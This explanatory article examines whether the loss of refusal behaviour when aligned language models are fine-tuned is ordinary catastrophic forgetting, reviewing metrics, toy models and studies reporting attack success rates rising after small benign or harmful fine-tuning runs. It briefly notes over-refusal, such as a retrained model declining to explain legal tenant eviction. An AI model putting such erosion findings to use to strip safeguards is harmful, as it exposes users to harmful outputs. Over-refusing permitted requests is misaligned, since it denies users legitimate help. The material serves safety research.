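# Is the loss of safety training under fine-tuning a case of catastrophic forgetting?

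## What are catastrophic forgetting and safety training?

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. Psychologists first described it in 1989, in a network of about a hundred units. It is now the central problem of continual learning, the field that studies how to train one model on a series of tasks while keeping what it learned earlier. Safety training, which is much newer, is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Further training can undo it, even when the new data are harmless. That loss may be a case of catastrophic forgetting, or it may have a different cause. The answer matters in practice because continual-learning research offers several kinds of remedy (replay of old examples, penalties on changing important weights, distillation from the earlier model), which may or may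 not work for safety training.

### Stages of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even small current models have billions of them. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly at each position to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting pretrained model has most of the finished product's knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering it. It may respond to a question with more questions. If asked for instructions to build a weapon, it may write them, since the internet contains text of that kind.

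Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs a request with a good response, and training raises the probability of each token in that response. Some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal.

Preference training comes next. People or another model compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. In the older method, a separate reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For a harmful request, the preferred response is the refusal. These stages produce an aligned model.

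Models are often trained further after safety training. A hospital might fine-tune an aligned model on its own summaries of patient records, or a programmer might fine-tune one on code. Benign fine-tuning is further training of this kind on data that contain no harmful requests or answers. Safety erosion is the weakening of trained safety behavior that can result.

### Refusals and how to measure them

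A refusal is a response that declines a request, such as "I can't help with that", with or without a reason. An aligned model generates refusals the same way it generates any other text, without a separate filter. It refuses because training has made the opening words of a refusal more probable than those of an answer. A change in the weights can therefore shift the probabilities back toward harmful compliance, which means answering a harmful request instead of refusing it.

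Researchers usually measure a model's safety by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that it answers harmfully. They use a fixed list of requests, often a few hundred. A model that gives harmful answers to 25 of 500 requests has an ASR of 5%. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, but fine-tuning experiments often involve no attacker, only plainly worded requests.

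A model's ASR depends heavily on how its responses are judged. The simplest method is a program that searches each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and marks every response without one as harmful. This gives a high ASR to a model so damaged by fine-tuning that it writes nonsense, and a low ASR to one that apologizes and then supplies the instructions. Many researchers instead have a second language model grade the responses against written criteria. Because lists and judges differ, a change in ASR within one experiment means more than a comparison of figures from two experiments.

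A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on ASR alone, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They test it with questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Together, the two measures help show what a model has lost. If ASR rises while over-refusal falls, the model has become less inclined to refuse anything. If ASR rises and over-refusal doesn't change, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Most experiments on safety erosion use open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and test refusals, which are only one part of what developers mean by safe behavior.

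### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found catastrophic forgetting while teaching a network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the experiment. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Within five passes through the twos, its score on the ones had fallen to 20%. After ten passes it was 1%, and after fifteen it was 0%.

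The network lost the ones because it was then trained on the twos alone, not because it lacked capacity. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, learned addition without trouble when problems of every kind were mixed in random order. People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives slowly lost their memory of those pairs after learning new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its memory of the first list collapsed.

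Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested a range of networks on a different task, studying items one after another and later recognizing them. The networks again quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, they also often became worse at telling items they had studied from items they had not. A network can therefore lose a distinction as well as stored answers, much as a language model can lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests as well as its refusals.

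French traces catastrophic forgetting to a single set of shared weights. A network stores each item it learns across many weights, which it also uses to store other items. This sharing lets the network generalize to new inputs and keep working when some units fail, but it also means that adjusting the weights to correct one item disturbs others.

How bad the disturbance gets depends on the training schedule. Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the addition network with 16 problems in each set and saw the same collapse on the ones problems, from 16 correct answers to an average of 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They then phased in new problems gradually while phasing out old problems, as a school arithmetic book does. After 35 passes without any ones problems, the network still answered 91% of them correctly. They attributed McCloskey and Cohen's result to strict blocking,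 where one kind of problem stops completely before the next begins. The problem remains for language models, because someone who fine-tunes an aligned model usually has no access to the safety examples its developer used and so trains in this blocked way.

### Stability, plasticity and the score for forgetting

The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named the problem of learning quickly without erasing earlier learning the stability-plasticity dilemma. Grossberg (2000), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, points out that people can learn a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting their parents' faces, but many learning algorithms don't guarantee this. Catastrophic forgetting is the extreme failure of stability. The opposite failure occurs when a model holds on to its old learning so firmly that it cannot learn anything new.

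Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) defined numerical measures of both failures in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Their forgetting score for a task is the model's best earlier accuracy on it minus its current accuracy. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on a task just after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of three further tasks. Its forgetting score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure, which starts from the accuracy just after learning, gives 0.2 because it does not count the temporary gain on the first task after the model learned the second. With several old tasks, the overall score is the average. A negative score means that later training improved accuracy on the old task.

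Intransigence is a model's inability to learn a new task. It is calculated as the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data together, minus the accuracy of the model trained on the tasks in sequence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) treats forgetting as a measure of stability and intransigence as a measure of plasticity.

The forgetting score can be calculated for refusals in the same way. If an aligned model refuses 95% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 60% after, its forgetting score is 0.35. Its ASR also rises by 0.35 if every response is either a refusal or a harmful answer. The second measure matters just as much here, because a method that protects refusals by preventing the model from learning the new task doesn't resolve the dilemma.

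### Relearning savings

A score of zero on an old task does not prove that the weights have lost what the network learned. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memories too weak for recall by how much faster a person relearned the material, and Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the idea to networks. Relearning savings are how much less training it takes to restore a lost behavior than it took to learn it. After training on the twos had reduced accuracy on the ones to 12.5%, three passes of retraining raised it to 86.3%, and five passes raised it to 97.5%.

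Quick recovery alone is weak evidence of savings. The retraining set also contained "threes" problems that the network had never seen, and over the first five passes it did about as well on those as on the "ones" problems. A clear advantage for the "ones" appeared only over 25 passes. A claim of savings therefore needs a comparison with new material of equal difficulty. French adds that later researchers found cases of forgetting that were not shallow in this sense.

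Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made a more careful comparison using a language model. The experiment taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. A control version saw the same names and answer words, but never the link between them. Both versions then trained on the same stream of new facts. After the model had partly forgotten the original facts, it relearned them faster than the control version learned them, in all three repetitions. Prior learning cut the updates needed by about 18% relative to facts the model had never seen. A version that had learned a wrong answer to the same question showed no such advantage, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. The model still slightly preferred the right answers when relearning began, but the advantage remained after a statistical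 adjustment for that. The saving is modest, and the experiment tested single facts in one small model, not a general habit such as refusing.

### Interference in a model with two weights

A simple model shows how new training damages old learning, and when it does not. The model has two inputs and two weights, both 0.5. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so for the input (1, 1) it outputs 1, the old answer. Training corrects an error by changing each weight in proportion to its input, so a weight does not change when its input is zero.

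Suppose the new task is to output 0 on the input (1, 0), where the model currently outputs 0.5. Only the first weight affects this output, so training lowers it to 0 and the weights become (0, 0.5). The model now outputs 0.5 instead of 1 on (1, 1), although the new example didn't involve that input. The two examples overlap because they share a weight, so fitting one can change the output on the other. The weights (0, 1) give the right output on both, so the damage was avoidable. Training that alternates between the old and new examples, the simplest form of replay, converges to those weights.

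Now suppose the new task is to output 1 on (1, −1), where the original model outputs 0. Training raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount, which gives (1, 0). Both weights have changed a good deal, but the changes cancel on the old input, so the model still outputs 1 there. This is the case of no overlap, and it shows that the size of a weight change is not a reliable measure of damage.

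In the last case, the new task is to output 0 on the old task's input, (1, 1). Training moves both weights to 0, so the model loses the old answer of 1. This case is a contradiction because no pair of weights can output both 1 and 0 on the same input. Replay can at best reach an output between the two.

One formula gives the change in the old answer in all these cases. Let *a* be the old input, *b* the new one, and *a·b* the sum of the products of their matching entries. If *e* is the model's output on *b* minus the correct output, then training until the error is gone changes the old answer by −*e*(*a·b*)/(*b·b*). The change is −0.5 for the overlapping example, 0 for the one without overlap and −1 for the contradiction. The damage grows with the error on the new example and with its overlap with the old one. French, in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, reported the same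 two factors in networks with hidden layers, where forgetting was worst when internal representations overlapped strongly and the output error was large. In such networks the overlap changes during training, so no formula this simple predicts the loss.

The addition facts were a case of overlap, since one network can hold both the ones and the twos at once. Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful requests with full answers deliberately contradicts its training to refuse them. Benign fine-tuning contains no harmful requests, so it cannot contradict a refusal in this strict sense, and overlap of some kind is the first explanation to check.

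## What would make the loss of safety ordinary forgetting?

"Catastrophic forgetting" clearly describes many cases of safety erosion, but the dispute is about what causes them. A forgetting score measures the loss of refusals without explaining it. Refusals may disappear because new training changes weights that they share with everything else the model learned. Safety erosion would then be another case of interference, and what researchers know about the loss of addition facts should apply to it. If refusals disappear because of something particular to them, or to the way safety training instills them, then calling the loss catastrophic forgetting is accurate but does little to explain it.

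### The view that they are the same

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two aligned models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. One pass through the Alpaca collection raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers named two possible causes: forgetting of the earlier alignment, and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since training a model to follow instructions may also teach it to follow harmful ones. They suggested continual-learning methods as a possible remedy but did not test them.

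Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, address the first cause. They treat a commercial fine-tuning service as a standard continual-learning problem, with safety training as task 1 and a customer's data as task 2, and compare several continual-learning methods on it. But if the customer's data include harmful examples, they write, the threat is "no longer catastrophic forgetting only", because the new examples conflict with what the model learned before. Others use the vocabulary of forgetting without arguing for it. For example, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a study of models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks, measures forgetting as the change in the rate of misaligned answers.

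The strongest claim comes from a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. The essay argues that refusals are learned features (internal patterns of activity that represent a concept) like any others. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does so regardless of what they were previously used for, so it should erode refusals and ordinary skills through the same interference. The essay adds that safety and forgetting researchers have developed similar remedies, such as replaying old examples and blocking weight changes that would damage old behavior. This is weak evidence for a shared cause, because a method that keeps a model from changing will protect almost any behavior. The essay also says that nobody appears to have applied tools from one field to the other, but Alssum and colleagues had already done so.

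### A toy experiment

The essay tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The model first learned an ordinary skill and a refusal, then trained on an unrelated third task. During that training, a monitor tracked internal signals, such as the size of each behavior's gradient, and raised an alert when one crossed a preset threshold. The essay predicted that the alert would come before the behavior failed.

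The prediction was wrong for the ordinary skill. Its accuracy fell below 90% between steps 10 and 20 in all three runs, before the alert at step 60. The refusal held until steps 210, 2000 and 300, so the alert came before it was lost. In this network, the refusal lasted at least ten times as long as the skill, the reverse of what people usually report about safety training.

The author attributes the difference to how deeply the network had learned each behavior. The gradient for the refusal was about 300 times smaller than that for the skill. The gap between the network's scores for refusing and for complying started at about 10 and shrank smoothly, halving every 40 to 150 steps. However, the step at which refusals stopped varied almost tenfold. A behavior can therefore weaken considerably before any output changes. The author calls this finding exploratory because it was noticed after the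 fact.

The essay reports other weaknesses. The network had a single hand-built refusal, whereas safety training in real models is more spread out and, by many accounts, shallower. In a control where the third task used a separate vocabulary, the refusal survived in two of three runs, but the skill fell just as fast as before, and the author has no firm explanation. The results are compatible with one mechanism working at two speeds, but they can't establish it because the two behaviors differed in strength as well as in content.

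### The view that forgetting is not enough

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Earlier research linked refusal to a few directions in this space. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) extract those directions from an aligned model and follow them through further training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, ten synthetic harmful examples were enough to make every measure worse. Their figures for standard fine-tuning of the same model are as follows:

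| Measure | Before | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: how much of the internal response to a harmful request lies along the original refusal directions | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Drift: how far the refusal directions themselves have turned (0 means not at all, 1 means completely) | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Interference: how much of the change caused by the new task lies along the refusal directions | 0.12 | 0.46 |
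| Attack success rate | 0.07 | 0.41 |

They conclude that the loss is "not adequately explained as generic catastrophic forgetting alone" and is instead a specific geometric failure. That conclusion needs a comparison with some other skill, but they measure drift only for refusal. They test the models on grade-school math, general instructions and reasoning questions only after fine-tuning. After standard fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples, the Llama model scored 76% on the math problems and had an attack success rate of about 70% on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. Without a math score from before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much math ability the model lost, even though these results look lopsided.

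A math score from before training would not settle the question either, because harmful examples contradict refusals but not arithmetic. Asif and Amiri's benign experiments avoid this problem, and the Llama model's attack success rate ended between 33% and 40% there too. But the only ordinary skill they tested in those experiments was the one they were training.

Internal drift also occurs in ordinary forgetting, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip et al., 2026) describes in terms of changes in a network's internal features. But drift does not reliably track the loss of safety. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) compared two ways of protecting the open model Mistral-7B: training it on written refusals and training it to match its own earlier outputs. Training on refusals turned the refusal direction further from its original position,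 yet produced the lower attack success rate.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does compare refusals with a control, answering science questions. The paper uses Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in given weights. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, peak sensitivity in part of the final layer rose 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science questions. Accuracy on the science questions dropped by only about 10%, while the attack success rate reached as high as 85.7%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition into a refusal. These results are better evidence of a separate cause than drift alone would be. However, the two behaviors were measured in different models, one trained for safety and the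 other on science questions, so differences in the earlier training could account for some of the gap.

### Equal loss under equal training

The most direct test of whether the loss of safety is ordinary forgetting is to teach one model a refusal and an ordinary skill with the same method, the same number of examples and the same final accuracy, then train it on something unrelated to both. Similar losses would favor ordinary forgetting, while a consistently larger loss of refusals would favor a separate cause.

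The matching is difficult because safety training usually comes late and may change the model very little, and an ordinary skill taught that way might be just as fragile. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that models lost more of their safety training when task training came after it than when the order was reversed. We would expect this from ordinary forgetting too, since the most recent training has had the least time to erode. As a further precaution, the toy experiment suggests measuring the model's margin of preference for the old behavior as well as its outputs.

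### The same predictors of loss

Another test could use error and overlap, the two factors that predict forgetting in small networks. Researchers could fit a rule based on these factors to the loss of ordinary skills alone, then use it to predict the loss of refusals. If the prediction holds, safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, even if refusals disappear faster than most skills. If refusals fall much further than predicted, the rule is missing something.

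Some mechanisms proposed to explain the loss of safety may not be specific to safety. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the first updates from an unrelated task can leave the weights that safety depends on almost unchanged, but the curvature of the new task's loss then bends later updates toward those weights. Early in training, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The same could happen to any skill that depends on a few sensitive directions. The mechanism would be evidence against ordinary forgetting only if it affected refusals more than other skills that depend on equally few directions.

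### The same direction of change

Interference can make a model answer more harmful requests, but it could equally make the model refuse harmless ones or write nonsense. A consistent shift toward compliance, with ASR rising and over-refusal falling, would suggest that the model is learning to comply from the new data, which is the second cause that Qi and colleagues proposed.

The shift alone is not decisive, because forgetting can also push behavior in a particular direction. A network trained only on new answers may start giving them to old questions. A better experiment holds the amount of training fixed and varies what the examples teach. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) comes close to this design, using harmless answers to prompts that the model tends to refuse. Within a fixed set of 1,000 examples, raising the share of these answers from 10% to 100% increased the attack success rate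 from 0.11 to 0.94. The remaining comparison is with equally long and equally unfamiliar training that doesn't teach the model to answer such prompts. If that training erodes refusals just as much, ordinary forgetting is enough to explain the loss, but if refusals survive it, what the examples teach matters more than interference.

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that image generators can relearn content that safety training had suppressed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that forgetting may also play a part when narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly, so forgetting is not always easy to separate from other causes.

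### Similar recovery

Lost refusals are often easy to restore. Guo and colleagues halved the attack success rate by starting each response with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing any weights. This suggests that safety training was hidden rather than erased, but that does not necessarily make its loss different from ordinary forgetting.

Ordinary tasks can also be easy to recover after they seem forgotten. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of new training. Attempts to recover the task at that point brought accuracy back to nearly 100%, and recovery still reached 96% at the end of the new training. Easy recovery of refusals therefore doesn't show whether their loss is ordinary forgetting. To count as different, refusals would have to return faster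 than an ordinary skill with the same training and the same loss, and both would need to be compared with the learning of new material, as in any test of relearning savings.

### The same remedies

If refusals and ordinary skills are lost for the same reason, methods that protect one should protect the other about as well. There are early signs of this. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies one method both to refusals and to math accuracy after training on code. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) selects training examples to preserve safety, and on one model, Qwen3, this also cut forgetting of ordinary tasks from 18.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

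If the same method preserves both math ability and refusals, that is only modest evidence that their loss has a single cause, because any method that limits change to the model helps to preserve both. A method that preserved only one would be more informative. Suppose a penalty on changing important weights, calculated separately for each behavior and applied at equal strength, protected math but not refusals. That result would be hard to explain by a single cause.

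Remedies that add new safety training should be considered separately. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, training on written refusals left Mistral with an attack success rate averaging 51 points below its level before any fine-tuning. A model that refuses far more than it did at the start has learned something new, so its low attack success rate doesn't measure how well the remedy preserved the old behavior.

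## Is safety lost faster than other skills, and does it return faster?

In most experiments that measure both refusals and other skills, fine-tuning damages refusals more. Refusals also come back after very little retraining. Whether either result shows that safety differs from other skills depends on how the model learned those skills and how researchers scored them.

Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, reviewing early experiments of this kind, describes refusals dropping sharply within five weight updates. But this quick loss doesn't show that safety is unusually fragile unless other skills survive the same training.

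### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues made the fullest comparison, in September 2026. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions: as released, with extra training on 256 safety examples, and with extra training on about 10,000. Both versions with extra training started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on HEx-PHI, a list of harmful requests. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

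They then fine-tuned every version on between 100 and 5,000 examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar public collection. The smallest run made five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20, so it updated the weights only 25 times. To see what else the models lost, they used three standard tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC-Easy (school science). These are the results for the released versions after training on Alpaca, in percent:

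| Model and measure | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: attack success rate | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama: MMLU | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama: BoolQ | 83.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| Llama: ARC-Easy | 82.2 | 70.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen: attack success rate | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen: MMLU | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen: BoolQ | 85.9 | 85.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen: ARC-Easy | 81.7 | 74.5 | 66.3 |

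After 100 examples, safety had clearly declined the most. Fine-tuning on Dolly gave similar results, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. Extra safety training did not reliably help. Llama's ASR rose to 59.6% in the version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples and to 85.7% in the version trained on 256, which was higher than in the released version. Both versions of Qwen with extra safety training ended with a higher ASR than the released one. In a version of Llama trained by direct preference optimization, ASR rose from 0% to 67.0%.

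The training was harsh enough, though, that Llama lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing on MMLU in 25 updates (the questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%). Few people would want to deploy a model that had lost so much general knowledge. After LoRA fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, Llama's attack success rate was 2.4% and its MMLU score barely changed.

As the last column shows, Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing between 100 and 5,000 examples, while its ASR hardly changed. In this experiment the model lost its refusals first, but it eventually lost general knowledge too.

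MMLU tests knowledge learned throughout pretraining, so it is a poor comparison for a habit learned late, such as refusal. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained separate copies of the models on particular skills and then on the 100 Alpaca examples. One skill was answering science questions from the SciQ dataset. After the Alpaca training, Llama's accuracy on these questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. Both losses are much smaller than the loss of refusals.

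But Llama had scored 92.6% on SciQ before its SciQ training, which produced no gain that the test could detect, so its accuracy came from earlier and much longer training. Only one of the four comparisons involved a clear gain. Training on questions about news articles raised Qwen's score from 32.1 to 39.4, and fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples then lowered it to 37.9, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. In the Qwen version with 256 extra safety examples, the same fine-tuning raised ASR from 0% to 72.4%, far above the released model's 7.3%. This is the experiment's best evidence that recently trained refusals are more fragile than a recently trained skill, but it covers only one skill in one model, and the experiment did not ensure that the model had learned the refusals and the skill equally firmly.

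### Three tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used gentler training and found a similar gap. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA to complete code, summarize German news and answer science questions, one task after another, in all six possible orders. Each task had 5,000 examples. Without any protection for safety, the average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

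The models retained the new tasks much better than safety. For the two tasks that were not trained last, the average forgetting score was at most 2.3 points. Only one or two rounds of training followed those tasks, compared with three for safety, but this difference doesn't explain the gap for Llama, whose attack success rate had already risen by 5 to 25 points after a single task.

The size of the safety loss varied a lot with the order of tasks and the model, so no single rate of loss describes refusals in general. Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% and was highest when science questions came last, with an average of 47.7% for those orders. When science questions came first, they raised its ASR only to 10.4%. The researchers also tested Gemma-2-9B as a check, and its ASR rose from 2.1% to an average of only 8.5%.

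The researchers also measured each skill differently. They scored code by its similarity to the correct text, summaries by word overlap with a reference, and science questions by accuracy. A two-point drop means something different on each scale and can't be converted directly into a change in ASR.

### Reversing the order of training

Ung and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training the same model on the same two tasks in both orders. They started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B and paired three ordinary question-answering tasks with three safety tasks, using 2,261 examples of each. In all nine pairs, the score on the first task fell more when that task was the safety one. The average drop was about 18 points for safety tasks and 4 for ordinary tasks.

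The most striking pair was BBQ, a test of social bias, and the ARC science questions. Accuracy on BBQ fell by 43.5 points after training on ARC, but accuracy on ARC fell by only 1.0 point after training on BBQ. Each task was trained first in one of the two cases, so training order alone can't explain the difference.

However, three of the nine pairs of safety and ordinary tasks account for most of the average safety loss, and none of the safety tasks tested refusal. Two were question-answering tasks, BBQ and judging whether a statement is toxic. The third, responding gracefully after an unsafe remark in a conversation, is the closest to refusal in form, and its score fell by at most 4.4 points. The toxicity score fell by 4 to 7 points after training on two of the ordinary tasks, but by 38 points, to near chance, after training on the other. That ordinary task and the toxicity task both have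 only two possible answers, so the pattern looks like interference between tasks that use the same kind of output.

Ung and colleagues offer an explanation that would apply to any skill. After training on each task, they measured how steeply its error rises as the weights move away from the trained solution. The steeper the rise, the more damage a small later change does. BBQ and toxicity had the steepest rises, while the conversation task, which lost little, had a gentler one. Across the six tasks, steepness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. The same rule therefore covers both safety and other tasks, as we would expect if this is ordinary forgetting, but six tasks are few, and two of them are far from the rest.

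### Why the scores are hard to compare

Two behaviors can have nearly the same test score even when the model is much closer to giving wrong answers on one than on the other, because the score only counts how often the model gives the right answer.

Suppose a model can begin a response in two ways, one right and one wrong. It gives each a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. If the right beginning's logit is higher by a margin *m*, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). A skill with a margin of 10 succeeds more than 99.9% of the time and a refusal with a margin of 4 succeeds 98% of the time, so both look secure on a test with a few hundred questions.

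Now suppose fine-tuning lowers both margins by 6. The skill still has a margin of 4 and succeeds 98% of the time. The refusal has a margin of −2, so its success rate drops from 98% to 12%. The same change in margin therefore looks like a collapse in safety and almost no loss of skill. If the model always picks the likelier beginning, as it does in many tests, the skill stays at 100% and the refusal falls from 100% to 0%.

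This may be part of what happened in the experiments above. Guo and colleagues measured a margin for refusals, the logit of the likeliest refusal word minus that of the likeliest compliant word at the start of the response. Before the Alpaca training, this margin became positive in the model's late layers. After the training, it never became positive, although the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer. They did not measure a margin for the science questions, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning reduced the margin more for refusals or whether refusals had a smaller margin to begin with. The earlier toy experiment, in which a refusal with a margin of about 10 outlasted an ordinary skill, suggests that the starting margin matters a great deal.

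Developers would still have good reason to worry about a small margin. But the problem would be that training had not established the refusals firmly, and any skill learned equally weakly would have the same problem.

Two other differences make the loss of safety look worse than the loss of other skills. Random answers still get a quarter of four-option questions right, whereas a refusal rate can fall to zero. An exam such as MMLU also covers thousands of separate facts, which a model loses one at a time, but refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so a single change could make many of them fail together.

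### How quickly refusals return

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% in both model families after the 100-example run. After a 5,000-example run, 50 were enough. The fixed refusal phrase, which needs no retraining, worked best in the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples, where it lowered ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%.

Other studies have also found that a small amount of safety data can restore safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that one safety example returned models to their original level of safety, even after fine-tuning on harmful data. Further examples added little safety and began to reduce performance on the new task. Ung and colleagues nearly restored performance on their safety tasks with 5% of the original safety data, or about 113 examples.

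General knowledge did not come back along with the refusals. After the 5,000-example run and retraining on 50 safety examples, the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples had an ASR of 0%, but its MMLU score had risen only from 30.6% to 32.7%. This does not show that safety recovers more easily than knowledge, because the retraining consisted of refusals, and no one tested whether training on 50 exam questions would restore the MMLU score.

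Low ASR after retraining also doesn't establish full recovery, because a model retrained only on refusals may refuse too much, and Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Another recovery experiment, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, shows how this could happen. It used ten refusals that the model had generated before it lost its safety training, and one of them declined to explain how to evict a tenant legally.

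The experiment also did not include a similar model with no safety training, given the same ten examples, and a claim of relearning savings requires that comparison. If that model also reached an ASR of 0%, the quick return would only show that refusing is easy to learn.

### Spurious forgetting

Ordinary skills can come back quickly too. Zheng and colleagues, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" for cases in which a model performs worse on an old task but still has the knowledge it needs. They divide performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. (The term has nothing to do with safety.) New training can disrupt task alignment while leaving the knowledge mostly intact.

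The sudden but reversible loss described earlier comes from their main experiment, which used facts about invented people. A small model first read facts about 100,000 of these people and learned to answer questions about them, then learned about 20,000 new people. To check whether the old facts were still there, the researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers.

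The collapse was about as abrupt as the loss of refusals. It took 150 updates, compared with 25 for Guo and colleagues, but they used a learning rate ten times higher, which made each update larger. When Zheng and colleagues cut their learning rate to a tenth, the collapse took about 1,000 updates instead of 200. Update counts from different experiments are therefore a poor guide to which behavior is more fragile.

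Some skills return without being retrained. The same researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. Its score on a task about the tone of financial statements fell from 71% to 0% after training on science questions, then rose to 62% after training on arithmetic. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 59% to about 24% after the arithmetic task and stayed there through two more tasks. These questions came from the same collection that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, where tasks lost very little performance on average, so ordinary skills do not reliably survive further training either.

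Refusals sometimes rebound in the same way. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, Mistral's ASR reached 72.9% after the first two tasks, then fell to 57.9% after training on code, without any safety examples. Llama's fell from 38.8% to 24.6% in another sequence that ended with code. Neither model's ASR returned to its original level.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism for this kind of rebound. When a model starts learning new facts, training shifts its internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. The shift hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in the way, and further training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause a slow, lasting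 loss.

The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Old facts returned on their own when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when the new facts concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, apparently because the shared shift remained useful. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from each weight change restored most of the old facts.

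The experiment did not include refusals, but the same mechanism could plausibly apply to them. If most refusals depend on the same few opening words, one shift toward answering could hide them all at once, and a few examples could reverse it. Refusals would then be lost and recovered quickly for the same reason these facts were.

Changing the prompt can also revive ordinary skills. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models regained performance on old tasks when given part of the correct reasoning or a prompt with irrelevant words added. As with a fixed refusal phrase, this recovery happened without any change to the weights.

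### The missing comparison

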